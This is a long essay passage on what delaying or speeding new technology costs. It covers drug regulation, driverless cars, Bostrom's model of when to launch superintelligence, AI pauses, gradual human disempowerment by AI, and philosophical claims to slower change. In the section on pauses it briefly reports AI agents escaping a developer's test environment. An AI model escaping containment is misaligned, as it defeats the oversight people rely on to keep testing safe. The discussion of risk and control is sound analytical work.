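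*After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by the security company VulnCheck, counts only 217 fixes and notes that Anthropic recorded just 15 new ones between early September and early November. According to KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), the 217 are flaws that Anthropic's public ledger marks as fixed, while the 629 include every patch that maintainers have released, whether or not they replied to the report. The larger number is the better measure of repairs. KIberblick also points out that VulnCheck sells data on software flaws, which may help to explain its harsh tone.

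Many of the unpatched reports are less alarming than the total suggests. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 straight to maintainers, and some of these may be false alarms. By November, the maintainers of curl, a widely used data-transfer tool, had assessed 25 of 34 such reports, rejecting 19 and rating the other six as low severity. Other reports were only a few weeks old, and maintainers usually get 90 days before a flaw is published. Attackers had exploited only two of the 442 published flaws that VulnCheck credits to Anthropic. *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) put the share across all AI-discovered flaws at about 1 percent in July.

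But the backlog also gives attackers time to find the flaws themselves. VulnCheck had warned that the longer a finding waits, the more likely somebody else is to discover the same flaw. By November, Anthropic had marked about 1,670 of its findings as duplicates, up from two in September.

Software owners fix flaws faster when they have staff to do it. Companies used one of Anthropic's publicly available models to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, mostly in their own code, and Mozilla fixed 271 in one version of its Firefox browser. So the capacity to fix mistakes can grow, as can the capacity to retrain workers. But hurrying is also risky. *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) links outages in November at Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the US Federal Aviation Administration to the rush to install patches.

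Some maintainers have asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly because they need time to design repairs. Slower reporting would make their work manageable, but it wouldn't make the software safer in the meantime, since the unreported flaws would still be there. It is safe only if attackers need longer to find a flaw than maintainers need to reach it in the queue.

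## What going slowly costs

Most delays do harm, as slower reporting of software flaws does, because people have to live longer with whatever problem the new technology would have solved. This harm is easy to overlook because its victims are hard to identify. Patients injured by a bad drug can be named and can sue, but nobody can say which patients would have lived if a good drug had arrived two years sooner. Economists have tried to measure this loss since the 1970s, starting with the regulation of medicines.

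### The drug lag

Around 1960, thousands of European women who had taken the sedative thalidomide gave birth to children with deformed limbs. American regulators had kept the drug off the market under the existing law, but the scandal helped a stricter law pass in 1962. Before then, a company had to show only that a new drug was safe, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had at most 180 days to object. The new law also required proof that the drug worked, removed the deadline, and gave the FDA control over tests on patients.

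The number of new drugs then fell by more than half. Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, reports that companies introduced 41.5 new chemical entities (drugs with a formula never sold before) a year from 1951 to 1962, and 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970. To find out how much of this was due to the law, he fitted an equation to the years 1948–62:

$$n_t = a + b\,X_{t-2} + c\,P_{t-2} - k\,N_{t-1}$$

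Here *n* is the number of new entities in year *t*. *X* and *P* measure prescriptions sold and spending on doctors about two years earlier, and *N* is the number of entities already introduced. A larger market attracts new drugs, and a larger stock of existing drugs leaves less room for new ones. After 1962, the equation predicts about 41 new drugs a year. The actual number was about 25 lower, and Peltzman attributed the whole gap to the law.

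That is a strong conclusion to draw from fifteen years of data, but we can check it against Britain. The United States introduced 1.13 times as many new drugs as Britain in 1960–61 and only 0.52 times as many in 1966–71, a relative fall of 54 percent. Peltzman's equation implies a 66 percent fall over the same years. So the law probably explains most of the decline, though perhaps not all of it.

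Losing 25 drugs a year does harm only if they worked, and supporters of the law thought many didn't. Peltzman reasoned that doctors would stop prescribing a useless drug once they had tried it, so he used later prescriptions to estimate how much money patients had wasted. He also checked his results against experts' ratings of drugs. He concluded that patients lost far more from the missing drugs than they saved on useless ones, and that the net loss was equivalent to a 5 to 10 percent tax on drug purchases.

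The economists Thomas McGuire, Richard Nelson and Thomas Spavins challenged Peltzman's method in the same journal in 1975. Its weak point is the assumption that doctors find out what works. That is reasonable for a painkiller, but not for a drug that cuts deaths after a heart attack from 10 percent to 8. A doctor with fifty such patients would expect about five deaths without the drug and four with it, and couldn't tell the difference from luck. Detecting such an effect takes a large trial, and the 1962 law gave companies a reason to run one. According to a 1977 essay on the Cato Institute's website, policy experts gave studies like Peltzman's an "exceedingly chilly reception", and there is no obvious way to settle the dispute, partly because people value the risks and benefits differently.

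The pharmacologist William Wardell, who popularized the term "drug lag", pointed to heart drugs called beta-blockers, several of which British doctors could prescribe years before American ones. When the FDA approved the beta-blocker timolol for survivors of heart attacks in 1981, it said the drug could save 7,000 to 10,000 lives a year. Each year of avoidable delay would have meant about that many more deaths. But the large Norwegian trial that established the benefit was published only that year. American caution also spared patients practolol, an earlier beta-blocker popular in Britain that turned out to damage the eyes and the lining of the abdomen. Its maker withdrew the tablets in the mid-1970s.

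A later reform gives better evidence about speed because it didn't change the standard of proof. In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge drug companies fees to hire more reviewers, in return for meeting deadlines. Tomas Philipson, Ernst Berndt and colleagues estimated in 2008 that the faster reviews had saved patients 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, and that patients had lost at most about 56,000 to drugs that companies later withdrew as unsafe. Much of the earlier delay had apparently come from a shortage of reviewers and had done little to make drugs safer.

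### Waiting for a safer car

In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the research institute RAND asked how safe self-driving cars should be before the public may use them. They compared a rule that allows the cars once they are 10 percent safer than the average human driver with rules that wait for 75 or 90 percent. They tested each rule under hundreds of combinations of assumptions about how fast the cars would spread and improve. In the long run, the 10 percent rule saved more lives under every combination, and under many it saved over half a million more.

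A car that is only 10 percent safer saves few lives at first. Most of the gain comes from starting the whole process sooner. Let *b*(*t*) be the lives saved per year, rising to a final level *B*. If a rule shifts the entire path back by *T* years, the total loss is

$$\int_0^\infty \left[\,b(t) - b(t-T)\,\right] dt = T B$$

Suppose 40,000 people a year die on the roads, and self-driving cars eventually do 90 percent of the driving and prevent 90 percent of the deaths that driving would otherwise cause. They would then save 32,400 lives a year, and a five-year delay would result in 162,000 more deaths, however slowly the cars spread at first.

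The case for releasing driverless cars early assumes that they will keep improving at least as fast as cars held back, and that an early disaster won't turn the public against them. In October 2023 a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street. California suspended Cruise's permit, and General Motors stopped funding the taxis a year later. Cruise's competitor Waymo kept operating, so the backlash didn't end driverless taxis altogether.

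In 2025 Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at Waymo compared 56.7 million miles driven by the company's driverless cars with human driving in the same cities. The driverless cars had 85 percent fewer crashes with serious injuries, with an uncertainty range of 39 to 99 percent, and 92 percent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. Americans drive that many miles in about nine minutes and cause less than one death on average over that distance, so the study covers too few miles to measure how many deaths the cars prevent.

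A single crash can attract more attention than these averages. In January 2026 a Waymo car hit a child near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries, and federal regulators opened an investigation. Waymo said the car braked from 17 miles an hour to under 6 before hitting the child, and that an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14.

If the injury figures are right, Waymo's cars would meet even RAND's 75 percent rule, at least in the cities where they drive. Kalra and Groves described a hard choice about whether to allow cars barely safer than human drivers. In those cities, that choice matters less than how long cars as safe as Waymo's take to reach everyone else.

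### Bostrom's surgery

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) extends this reasoning to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost everything. He compares building it to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die. About 170,000 people die every day, mostly from diseases and aging that he expects a superintelligence to cure. He considers only the interests of people alive now, which philosophers call a person-affecting view.

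His simplest rule is to launch if the chance of survival times life expectancy with the technology exceeds life expectancy without it:

$$(1-x)\,L_1 > L_0$$

where *x* is the risk that the launch kills everyone. For *L*₀, he takes a worldwide life expectancy of about 73 years, subtracts the median age of just over 30, and rounds to 40 years. For *L*₁, he notes that healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries die at a rate of about 0.07 percent a year. Someone who faced that risk forever would live another 1/0.0007, or about 1,400, years on average. The rule then allows any risk below 1 − 40/1,400, which is 97 percent. At exactly 97 percent, people could expect 0.03 × 1,400 = 42 more years, slightly more than the 40 they have now. The threshold depends heavily on the enormous gain in lifespan. If superintelligence raised remaining life expectancy only from 40 to 60 years, the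 threshold would be 33 percent.

But people can also wait while researchers make the technology safer. Let *m*₀ and *m*₁ be the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, 1/40 and 1/1,400, and let *r* be the rate at which safety research reduces the risk of extinction. Bostrom's formula for the best date implies launching once the risk has fallen to

$$P^* = \frac{m_0 - m_1}{m_0 + r}$$

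If research removes 10 percent of the remaining risk each year, *r* is 0.105 and *P*\* is 18.6 percent. At that level of risk, waiting another year would lower the risk of extinction by about two percentage points. But about 2 percent of people would die during that year who would otherwise have survived the launch and enjoyed the benefits.

| Share of remaining risk removed each year | Launch when risk reaches | Wait if risk is now 20% | Wait if risk is now 80% |
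|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | 18.6% | 8 months | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.9 years |

A short wait is enough if safety work progresses quickly. If it progresses slowly, waiting is worthwhile only when the risk of launching is very high, because otherwise more people die during the wait than the added safety would save.

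The best date also depends on a person's age. By the same formula, with 10 percent progress, someone with ten years left to live should want to launch when the risk is 48 percent, while someone with sixty years left should wait until it falls to 13 percent. Bostrom concludes that the old, the sick, and poor people with less to lose should usually want superintelligence sooner. A government that gives extra weight to the worst-off would therefore launch earlier.

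### Discounting and diminishing returns

In these results, a year of life in the distant future is worth as much as one next year. If people discount the future by 3 percent a year, 1,400 more years are worth only about 33 years today, and 40 more years are worth about 18. In a choice between launching now and never, the highest acceptable risk then falls from 97 to 44 percent. It rises to 72 percent if life after the launch is also twice as good.

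Most people also get less out of each additional year as their lives grow longer. When Bostrom allows for this, using a typical figure from health economics, the highest acceptable risk becomes about 61 percent. The waiting times change less. With a 20 percent risk and 10 percent progress, the best wait is 8 months in the basic model and 2.6 years with discounting. It drops to zero if life after the launch is twice as good, and rises to 1.1 years when diminishing returns are added.

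The figure for diminishing returns may be too low for a gamble with everybody's life. Without discounting, it implies that a person with forty years left would accept a coin toss between immediate death and about 102 more years. Many people would surely refuse.

### Why pause late

Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest just after developers have built a superintelligent system, because researchers can then study the system itself and use it to help them. In one of his scenarios, research removes 5 percent of the remaining risk per year during the five years before the system exists. Once it exists, the rate is 70 percent a year for about four months, 25 percent for the following year, and 5 percent after that. A pause of 1.3 years right after the system is built therefore cuts the risk by almost half, while the five earlier years cut it by less than a quarter.

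If the starting risk is 20 percent and someone controls the whole schedule, the best plan in this scenario is to build the system immediately, pause for 1.3 years, and launch 3.7 years earlier than planned. Bostrom's slogan for this is "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He would also let safety tests determine the length of the pause, launching quickly after repeated passes and delaying for a long time after failures.

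The rates of safety progress in this scenario are assumptions, and the plan works only if the pause happens. A developer who hurries and then skips the pause launches at a risk of 20 percent, whereas taking five years without hurrying would have lowered the risk to 15.5 percent. Bostrom notes that any company's lead over its competitors is only a few months, which leaves little time for one company to pause alone.

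His model also places all the danger at launch. But systems can do harm while developers are still testing them, as the agents that escaped from OpenAI's test environment did. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) compares early and late pauses when each stage of development is dangerous. Safety research done earlier protects more stages, but some of it becomes obsolete as models improve. If each unit of added capability makes half of the remaining research obsolete, only an eighth is still useful after three units. An early pause is therefore best when the intermediate models are dangerous and the research stays useful.

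A pause can also backfire. Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways, including a pause so early that people refuse a later one, a military exemption that moves the work into secret programs, and a temporary ban that becomes permanent. Chips and algorithms might also keep improving during the pause, leading to a dangerous leap in AI once it ends. A commenter on the online forum LessWrong objected that most of these are failures to pause properly, and so don't count against a pause that works. The objection is logically correct, but governments have to choose among the pauses they can carry out.

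### If future people count

Bostrom once argued for nearly the opposite priority. In "Astronomical Waste" (2003), he calculated that every second of delay in settling other galaxies forgoes an immense number of possible lives. He still put safety ahead of speed, because the settled future could last for billions of years. Even a long delay would lose only a tiny share of that future, while extinction would lose all of it. If the future lasts a billion years, lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point is worth a delay of ten million years. He added that speed matters more to anyone who counts only existing people, so the two papers are consistent and differ in which people they count.

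A LessWrong reader of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* tested how much the newer result depends on this choice by supposing that people would give up 10 percent of their own life expectancy for all future generations. If the risk starts at 20 percent and falls by 10 percent a year, the optimal wait then grows from 8 months to 11 years. People could still expect to live about 1,000 more years, and by Bostrom's formula the risk at launch would fall from 18.6 percent to about 6 percent. So his case for a quick launch holds only if people give future generations almost no weight.

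The mathematician Olle Häggström doubts that most people care so little about future generations. In *Full speed ahead!*, he writes that he cares about them himself, and that Bostrom's paper ignores this preference because it considers only people now living. He also thinks most people would reject even a 1 percent chance of dying soon in an AI disaster in return for living to 1,000. His main objection is that Bostrom says nothing about consent. Häggström thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone takes such a gamble.

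Häggström also objects that readers will take Bostrom's paper as a case for speed, while Bostrom can answer any complaint by saying he was only working out what one moral view implies. Bostrom does say that the analysis supports no particular policy. But his abstract also describes high risks of catastrophe as often "worth accepting", and a busy official is more likely to remember that phrase.

Several LessWrong commenters raised similar objections, and Bostrom replied to some of them. He wrote that he doesn't endorse the person-affecting view as the whole truth but thinks it deserves weight alongside others, and that an analysis of consequences can inform a choice no matter who ought to make it. When Oliver Habryka, who runs the site, called the view an absurd basis for public decisions, Bostrom answered that governments spend far more on living citizens than on people in the distant future.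 Habryka replied that caring less about future people is very different from being indifferent to extinction. This seems right, and in the 10 percent calculation even a little concern for future people changes the result a lot.

Another commenter noticed a footnote that allows *x* to mean the share of people who die. The simple rule would then favor killing 97 percent of humanity for certain so that the other 3 percent could live for 1,400 years. Bostrom answered that the rule only identifies what raises average life expectancy, not what is acceptable, and that killing people may differ morally from letting a technology go ahead. But anyone who cares about the future should find the gamble even worse than the killing, because it would probably leave no survivors to rebuild.

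The formula sets a fixed level of risk at which to launch, and the risk will eventually fall to that level as long as research keeps lowering it. This answers one commenter's objection that the model would put off the launch forever, since each new generation would also have 40 years to live and prefer to wait. A better objection is that the simple rule leaves out ways of saving lives without superintelligence. Bostrom agrees that treatments for aging would justify a longer wait, because fewer people would die during it, but he doesn't expect them to help much soon.

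### Growth or longer lives

Much of the enthusiasm for AI concerns wealth, which turns out to justify far less risk than longer life does. In "The A.I. Dilemma" (2024), the economist Charles Jones considers an AI that makes consumption grow by 10 percent a year but has a 1 percent chance each year of killing everyone. Society can switch it off at any time and keep the gains. It should do so when

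$$g = \delta\, v(c)$$

where *g* is the growth rate, δ (delta) is the yearly risk, and *v*(*c*) is the value of a year of life divided by yearly consumption *c*. In the United States *v* is about 6, since economists value a year of life at roughly $250,000 and people consume about $40,000. As people get richer, *v* rises, because extra spending adds less to their lives and they have more to lose.

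When society should switch the AI off depends heavily on how fast *v* rises. If a person with twice the consumption values an extra dollar half as much, *v* reaches 10 after forty years. By then people consume 55 times as much as at the start, but there is a one-in-three chance that everyone is dead. If the richer person values the extra dollar only a quarter as much, society should switch the AI off after four and a half years, when the chance that everyone is dead is about 4 percent.

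In the second case, even unlimited wealth would justify a one-time risk of at most 14 percent, because it would raise the value of a year of life only from 6 to 7. If AI also doubled the years that people had left, the acceptable risk would rise to 57 percent (ignoring discounting). People tire of extra spending much sooner than of extra years, which explains why Bostrom's thresholds are so high. So an AI company can't justify a serious risk of extinction by promising growth alone, without a credible case that its technology will help people live longer.

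### Longer exposure to danger

Going slowly can even make extinction more likely if progress would end some other danger. Leopold Aschenbrenner and Philip Trammell make this argument in *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024). A society may be advanced enough to build terrible weapons but not yet rich enough to spend much on protection. As it grows richer, it values safety more and spends more on it, so the yearly risk first rises and then falls. The total danger along the way is

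$$H = \int \frac{h(A)}{s}\,dA$$

where *h*(*A*) is the yearly risk at technological level *A* and *s* is the speed at which society moves through the levels. Doubling the speed halves the total. If a dangerous period lasts 50 years with a risk of 1 percent a year, the chance of surviving it is 61 percent. If faster progress shortens the period to 25 years, the chance is 78 percent. Stopping halfway is worst of all, because the danger then never ends.

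The argument assumes that the yearly risk depends only on how advanced the technology is. If moving twice as fast doubles the yearly risk, because safety measures lag behind, society gains nothing by hurrying. Some risks also come from the change itself. Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) distinguishes state risks, which last as long as society remains in a vulnerable condition, from transition risks, which come from leaving it. Superintelligence might protect people against engineered diseases or nuclear war, but launching it is a transition risk.

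Bostrom's formula can weigh the risk of launching against the other dangers humanity faces while it waits, if the aim is humanity's survival rather than the lives of individuals. The yearly risk of extinction from other causes then replaces the yearly death rate of 2.5 percent. Suppose that risk is 0.1 percent and a successful launch would remove it. If the launch risk is 20 percent and falls by 10 percent a year, the best wait is 29 years, compared with 8 months when only living people count. If the risk from other causes were 1 percent a year, the best wait would be 8 years. Other dangers are therefore a good reason not to wait forever, but they are a reason to hurry only if they are very large.

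### Reforms that stall halfway

Delay also gives opponents time to organize. Economists debated this after communism fell, when governments in eastern Europe had to choose between reforming everything at once and reforming in stages. Mathias Dewatripont and Gérard Roland made the best-known case for stages in papers from the 1990s. Suppose a reform is equally likely to bring a gain of 10 or a loss of 12. On average it loses 1, so voters reject it. If a first stage reveals which outcome is coming, and turning back means losing only 2, the average result is a gain of 4, and voters agree to try it.

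If voters can easily reverse a bad reform, opponents can stop a good one in the same way. If opponents have a 5 percent chance each year of blocking a reform, a two-year reform has about a 90 percent chance of completion, and a ten-year reform only about 60 percent. Colombia's government feared something similar when it sped up its trade reform.

People who gained from the first stages of a reform can block the later ones, as can people who lost. In "Winners Take All" (1998), the political scientist Joel Hellman found that early winners often did most to stall reform in post-communist countries. Some factory managers, for example, bought goods at low state prices and sold them at market prices, and completing the reform would have ended their profits. Dewatripont and Roland propose beginning with the stages that create supporters for the rest. That requires knowing in advance who will gain,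 and these governments often didn't know.

Going slowly gives opponents more time to block a technology. This danger is greatest where every step requires permission, whereas most technologies spread from firm to firm without a vote. If cities admit driverless taxis one at a time, for example, taxi drivers elsewhere have years to campaign against them, even if the early results are good.

### Losses too slow to notice

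A slow change for the worse can also continue for a long time before anyone resists it. Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could lose control of their societies to AI without any sudden takeover. Governments need citizens to pay taxes and serve as soldiers and officials, and companies need workers and customers. This need gives ordinary people some power even where their legal rights are weak, but that power disappears as AI takes over the work.

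Each step toward automation can make sense to whoever takes it. A company that keeps slower human managers loses business to one that doesn't, and a government that refuses to automate falls behind its rivals. People's losses of influence also reinforce one another, because companies that no longer need workers can spend their profits on lobbying for laws that suit them. If people's share of important decisions shrank by 2 percent a year, half of it would be gone after 35 years, although no single year would look alarming. The slow fall in handloom weavers' pay gave similarly little warning.

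This argument for speed is weaker than it looks. A sudden loss of control might provoke more resistance, but it might also leave people unable to resist. A slow loss at least leaves time for elections and new laws, if voters notice what is happening. They are more likely to notice if someone compares each year with the starting point instead of with the year before. In the example, the yearly loss never exceeds 2 percent, but the total passes 10 percent in the sixth year.

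## Whether people have a moral claim to slower change

If the landowner supports the thirty-six waiting families and has checked that sheep won't ruin the soil, the quick clearance makes nobody poorer and every risk has been examined. Some philosophers would still think the families had a complaint. They might point to the families' attachment to the village, the plans they made when it looked permanent, their lack of any say, or somebody else getting the wool.

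### Attachment to what exists

The best-known appeal to attachment is the British philosopher Michael Oakeshott's 1956 essay "On Being Conservative". He used "conservatism" to mean a temperament rather than a political program. According to the extracts in Pulled Quotes' *Michael Oakeshott on being a conservative*, a conservative person values familiar things because they are familiar, and feels the grief of a loss more sharply than the excitement of something new.

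Such a person also prefers "a slow rather than a rapid pace", in a passage by Oakeshott that Pollack's *Oakeshott On Conservatism, Cont’d* (2009) quotes. Oakeshott's reason there is that a slow pace lets people learn as they go, but that reason no longer applies once the owner has checked the soil. He gives a different reason in a passage quoted in The Tory Imagination's *All that we really know is that we're really living* (2013). People's identity depends on what they are used to, so every change threatens it a little. They cope by holding on to what isn't changing while they get used to what is, which works only if enough stays the same.

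Suppose a villager will lose ten things she cares about, such as her house, her neighbors and her church, and needs two years to get over each. If she loses one every two years, she grieves for one thing at a time for twenty years. If she loses all ten at once, she grieves for ten things for two years. If losses add up, the total is the same either way. But if her pain grows with the square of the number of things she is grieving for, her total pain is 1² × 20 = 20 if the losses are spread out and 10² × 2 = 200 if they come at once. Oakeshott's argument therefore depends on losses making one another worse. That is plausible here, since her neighbors would have helped her bear the loss of the house. Some people would still rather get it over with, and Oakeshott was describing one temperament, not how most people react.

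The Marxist philosopher G. A. Cohen defended something similar from the left. Cohen (2011), in *Rescuing conservatism*, argues for a bias toward keeping valuable things even when something more valuable could replace them. Reviewing the book that contains the essay, Bader (2013), in *Finding Oneself in the Other*, expresses the bias as a condition for replacing *x* with *y*:

$$y - x > \Delta(x)$$

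Here *x* and *y* stand for the value of each thing, and Δ(*x*) is the extra weight that *x* gets because it exists. If the village is worth 100 and the extra weight is 20, the owner should clear it only if the pasture would be worth more than 120.

This condition bears on whether to clear the village but hardly at all on how fast, because it doesn't mention time. Bader finds it unclear whether Cohen would want to delay a replacement that is coming anyway, since delay gives the old thing more years and the new thing fewer. The condition can even favor sudden change. A single increase in value from 100 to 130 meets it, but three separate increases of 10 do not. A defender of Cohen could answer that a college that changes slightly every decade is still the same college, so small steps don't replace anything. But Cohen also objected to some slow replacements, such as a man gradually exchanging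 his body parts for artificial ones.

*Conservatism and Justified Attachment* (Quigley 2024) discusses that example and connects attachment with time more successfully. On this account, people become attached to things they deal with regularly. Losing them hurts, and most people grieve before they accept a replacement and the old attachment fades. Rapid changes can bring the next loss before people have recovered from the last one, or replace things before anybody becomes attached to them. If an office changes its software every six months and the staff need a year to feel at home with a program, they will never feel at home with any of them. They lose little each time, but Quigley thinks that people who accept nothing as settled tend to be less happy.

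None of this shows that other people have to slow down. The blog Philosophy Etc (2008) replied to Cohen that nobody would swap the people they love for better relationships with strangers, and that this shows only that love biases our preferences, which is fortunate for us. The objection weakens Cohen's claim about extra value more than it weakens Quigley's argument, because the pain of a broken attachment is real whether or not the attachment is rational. A decent government would count that pain along with other harms, but that doesn't settle how much it should count. In a passage quoted in Harry's *The Truth in Conservatism* (2007), Cohen declined to say how far his principle should yield to other principles. Unless the principle is given some weight, the owner can't use it to decide whether to take two years, ten or forty.

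People also become attached to arrangements that hurt others. A commenter on Pollack's post listed the abolition of slavery, votes for women and civil rights as just changes that conservatives resisted. Monk (2021), in *A Shott in the Dark*, suspects that Oakeshott's temperament comes most easily to comfortable people. A review on the legal site Jotwell reports the usual answer that conservatives don't uphold any institution at all costs. Cohen can also answer the objection, because the bias he defends protects only things that have value.

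These answers concern the endpoint, but a slow pace can prolong an unjust arrangement even after people have agreed to end it. When Britain abolished slavery in most of its empire in 1833, Parliament made most of the freed people work for their former owners for up to six more years as "apprentices". The colonies ended the scheme early, in 1838, after protests. The delay spared the planters an abrupt change but subjected the people they had enslaved to years more of forced labor. Attachment is a good reason for going slowly only when the burden of waiting falls mainly on the people who want to wait.

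### Plans built on expectations

A doctor may be over thirty when she finishes training. If a machine then takes over her specialty, an income from the government doesn't give her back those years or the use of her skill. She might say that she planned her life reasonably, and that a technology should not spread faster than people can complete the plans they have begun.

Lawyers have long debated a similar claim by people who lose from a change in the law. Kaplow (1986), in *An Economic Analysis of Legal Transitions*, argued that uncertainty about government is much like any other uncertainty, which we normally leave people and markets to deal with. Kaplow (2003), in *Transition Policy*, uses medical school as an example. The return on a medical degree depends on future rules about tax, health insurance, immigration and malpractice, and everyone knows that such rules change. He thinks the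 appeal to expectations is circular. Whether people can reasonably expect protection from change depends on whether governments provide it, so we can't use those expectations to decide whether governments should.

Kaplow's other objection is the one that Colombia's trade reform raised, that protection weakens people's reasons to prepare. He compares it to disaster relief. If a government pays for half of all flood damage, people build too much on land that floods. The same can happen with careers. Suppose training costs $100,000 and raises later earnings by $150,000 if the occupation survives, but by nothing if a machine takes it over. Training is worthwhile if the chance of survival, *p*, is above two-thirds. Now suppose the government promises to refund half the cost to anyone whose occupation disappears. A student gains on average, in thousands of dollars, if

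$$150p + 50(1-p) > 100$$

which is true whenever *p* is above one-half. Between one-half and two-thirds, students will train for work that returns less on average than the training costs. A promise to hold the machine back would have much the same effect.

Kaplow ranks delay among the worst forms of relief because it lets the old harm continue and gives newcomers time to join the trade. Compensation lets the change go ahead at once, and grandfathering, which exempts people already in the trade, at least excludes newcomers. He often prefers to carry out most of a reform immediately. For example, if carrying out a share *s* of a reform yields a benefit of 2*s* − *s*², then 90 percent of the reform yields 99 percent of the benefit. A delay that protected people equally well would lose about 10 percent of the benefit.

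All this applies better to companies than to doctors. A company can have thousands of shareholders, each with money in many other companies, and Kaplow stresses how many reforms fall on such firms. A doctor has one career, and no insurer will cover it against automation. The argument about incentives also assumes that people can see the danger coming. Someone who chose a specialty in 2005 could hardly have allowed for the AI of 2026, since even expert forecasters have underestimated AI progress over eighteen months. If people couldn't foresee a danger, they had no incentive to prepare for it that relief could weaken. Kaplow accepts that people misjudge some risks, but he favors compulsory insurance as the remedy, with premiums that rise with the risk.

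Steven Shavell's *On Optimal Legal Change, Past Behavior, and Grandfathering* gives a reason to protect people who have already adapted to the old rules. Adjusting to a new rule is costly, and the benefit is only the improvement over what they achieved by obeying the old one. If a factory already has a filter that removes 80 percent of its smoke, a new filter that removes 90 percent costs the full price but removes only another 10 percentage points. It may be better to require the new filter only in new factories. A similar policy for jobs would let machines fill new posts first and keep existing staff, much as AT&T could have cut most of its operator jobs by not replacing operators who left.

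Kaplow also insists on treating gains and losses alike, which is awkward for anyone who believes people have a right to have their expectations met. An electrician whose pay doubles because of data centers had no more reason to expect that than a translator had to expect her pay to collapse. If the translator is owed something because her plans went wrong, it is hard to see why the electrician shouldn't give up part of the windfall. People who ask for slower change seldom mention this implication.

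### Who chooses the pace

The villagers might mind the clearance less if they had agreed to it. Vogt (2016), in *How fast should we innovate?*, asks how fast a particular innovation should proceed and who, if anyone, should control its speed. Vogt is a chemist, and his answer concerns physical products, not software. Many devices contain scarce metals, and he cites a study of 62 metals that found none with a substitute for all of its major uses. He wants governments to slow minor upgrades to such devices, make products last longer, and speed up research on more plentiful materials.

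The political scientist Edward Woodhouse replied in the same journal that "we" is the wrong word, because most people don't innovate at all. Eleven of the twenty companies that spent the most on research were American, and the other nine came from six countries. Most of humanity has no influence on how fast these companies move. He also disputed that nobody could slow them down. American taxpayers were then paying about $150 billion a year for research, and companies could deduct the cost of developing new products from their taxes.

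As a thought experiment, Woodhouse suggests allowing that deduction only for innovations certified as high social priorities. Companies could still develop anything else at their own risk. He thinks this might halve the number of innovations, which would leave people more time to examine the rest, but he admits the idea is outlandish by current standards.

But slower change doesn't by itself give anybody a say. If the landowner clears one holding a year without asking, the families have forty years to talk about it and still no vote. Time matters only because deliberation takes some, and it may take less than people assume. Ireland's Citizens' Assembly, a group of ninety-nine randomly chosen people, considered the country's abortion law over five weekends from November 2016, and the country voted in May 2018. Suppose a similar process began when AI had reached 10 percent of its final adoption.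 Eighteen months later, adoption would be at 15 percent on Levy Yeyati's slow path and 33 percent on his fast one. Even on the fast path, most of the decision would still be open. (The Irish had already been arguing about abortion for decades, so a new subject might need longer.)

Slow procedures can also let the best-organized group decide. Suppose software could replace 500 notaries, who would each lose $40,000 a year, and save two million customers $20 each. Customers would gain $40 million in total and notaries would lose $20 million. Yet any notary would give up a day to attend a hearing, while hardly any customer would, and each further hearing makes the imbalance worse. Kaplow warns of a similar problem when governments grant relief case by case, because people then spend money lobbying for it.

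Woodhouse could reply that speed also favors an organized group, the companies selling the software, which he thinks already have most of the money and expertise on their side. He seems right, so customers and workers without a strong professional body can lose out at either pace. He suggests learning from online voting and product ratings, but that would mostly give more influence to people who spend a lot of time online. Choosing participants at random and setting a deadline deals with the problem better, without requiring the technology to be slow.

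### Who loses first

In Oakeshott's view, innovation always brings some loss and never spreads loss and gain equally. The studies of telephone operators and factory towns support this view, since most of the harm fell on people already in the threatened jobs. A person can object to this even if compensation keeps everyone's income up. The families in the village give up their homes so that the owner can sell wool, and their rent money doesn't make them partners in the business. If the owner waited for each household to leave or die out, nobody would have to give up a home for someone else's benefit.

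Delaying a technology can also harm people. If a country delays one by five years, a sixty-year-old clerk may keep her job until she retires, while a patient with four years to live dies before the cure arrives. Neither would be around to share the later gains of the path that hurts them, but money can make up for much of the clerk's loss and none of the patient's. So when a technology saves lives, compensating the clerk and going ahead is fairer than waiting. Her objection is much stronger when the technology only saves customers a few minutes on the phone. If the same technology does both, a hospital can adopt it for diagnosis while an insurance company keeps its clerks.

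The philosophers Bostrom and Ord (2006), in *The Reversal Test*, consider the related complaint that a new benefit would reach only some people at first. They ask whether it would be better if nobody had expensive AIDS drugs, or if nobody had learned to read when only elites were taught. It surely would not. But their examples don't answer the clerk's complaint. Teaching elites to read didn't make anyone else illiterate, whereas she loses her job because someone else uses the machine.

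### Would a still slower pace be better?

Bostrom and Ord mainly discuss status quo bias, the habit of preferring things as they are for no good reason. In one study they cite, two groups of Californians, one with very reliable electricity and one with unreliable electricity, chose among the same six combinations of price and reliability. About 60 percent of each group chose what they already had, and about 6 percent chose what the other group had.

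Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord's reversal test is a way of detecting status quo bias. People who think that both raising and lowering some quantity would be bad should explain why the present level happens to be the right one, because few of the possible levels can be better than those just above and below. Bostrom and Ord apply the test to human intelligence. Most people who oppose raising it would also oppose lowering it, and would struggle to explain why evolution stopped at the ideal point.

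Bostrom and Ord's reversal test also applies to the pace of change, which they don't discuss. Someone who opposes faster adoption of AI should say whether slower adoption than today's would be an improvement. If not, they should explain why the current pace, which nobody chose, is the right one. They might answer that society has adapted to roughly this pace, since schools, pensions and mortgages all assume careers that last for decades. Bostrom and Ord accept a similar argument about the size of the human heart, which evolution has fitted to the size of the body. But such arguments hold only while the surroundings stay the same, and institutions can change much faster than the human body evolves.

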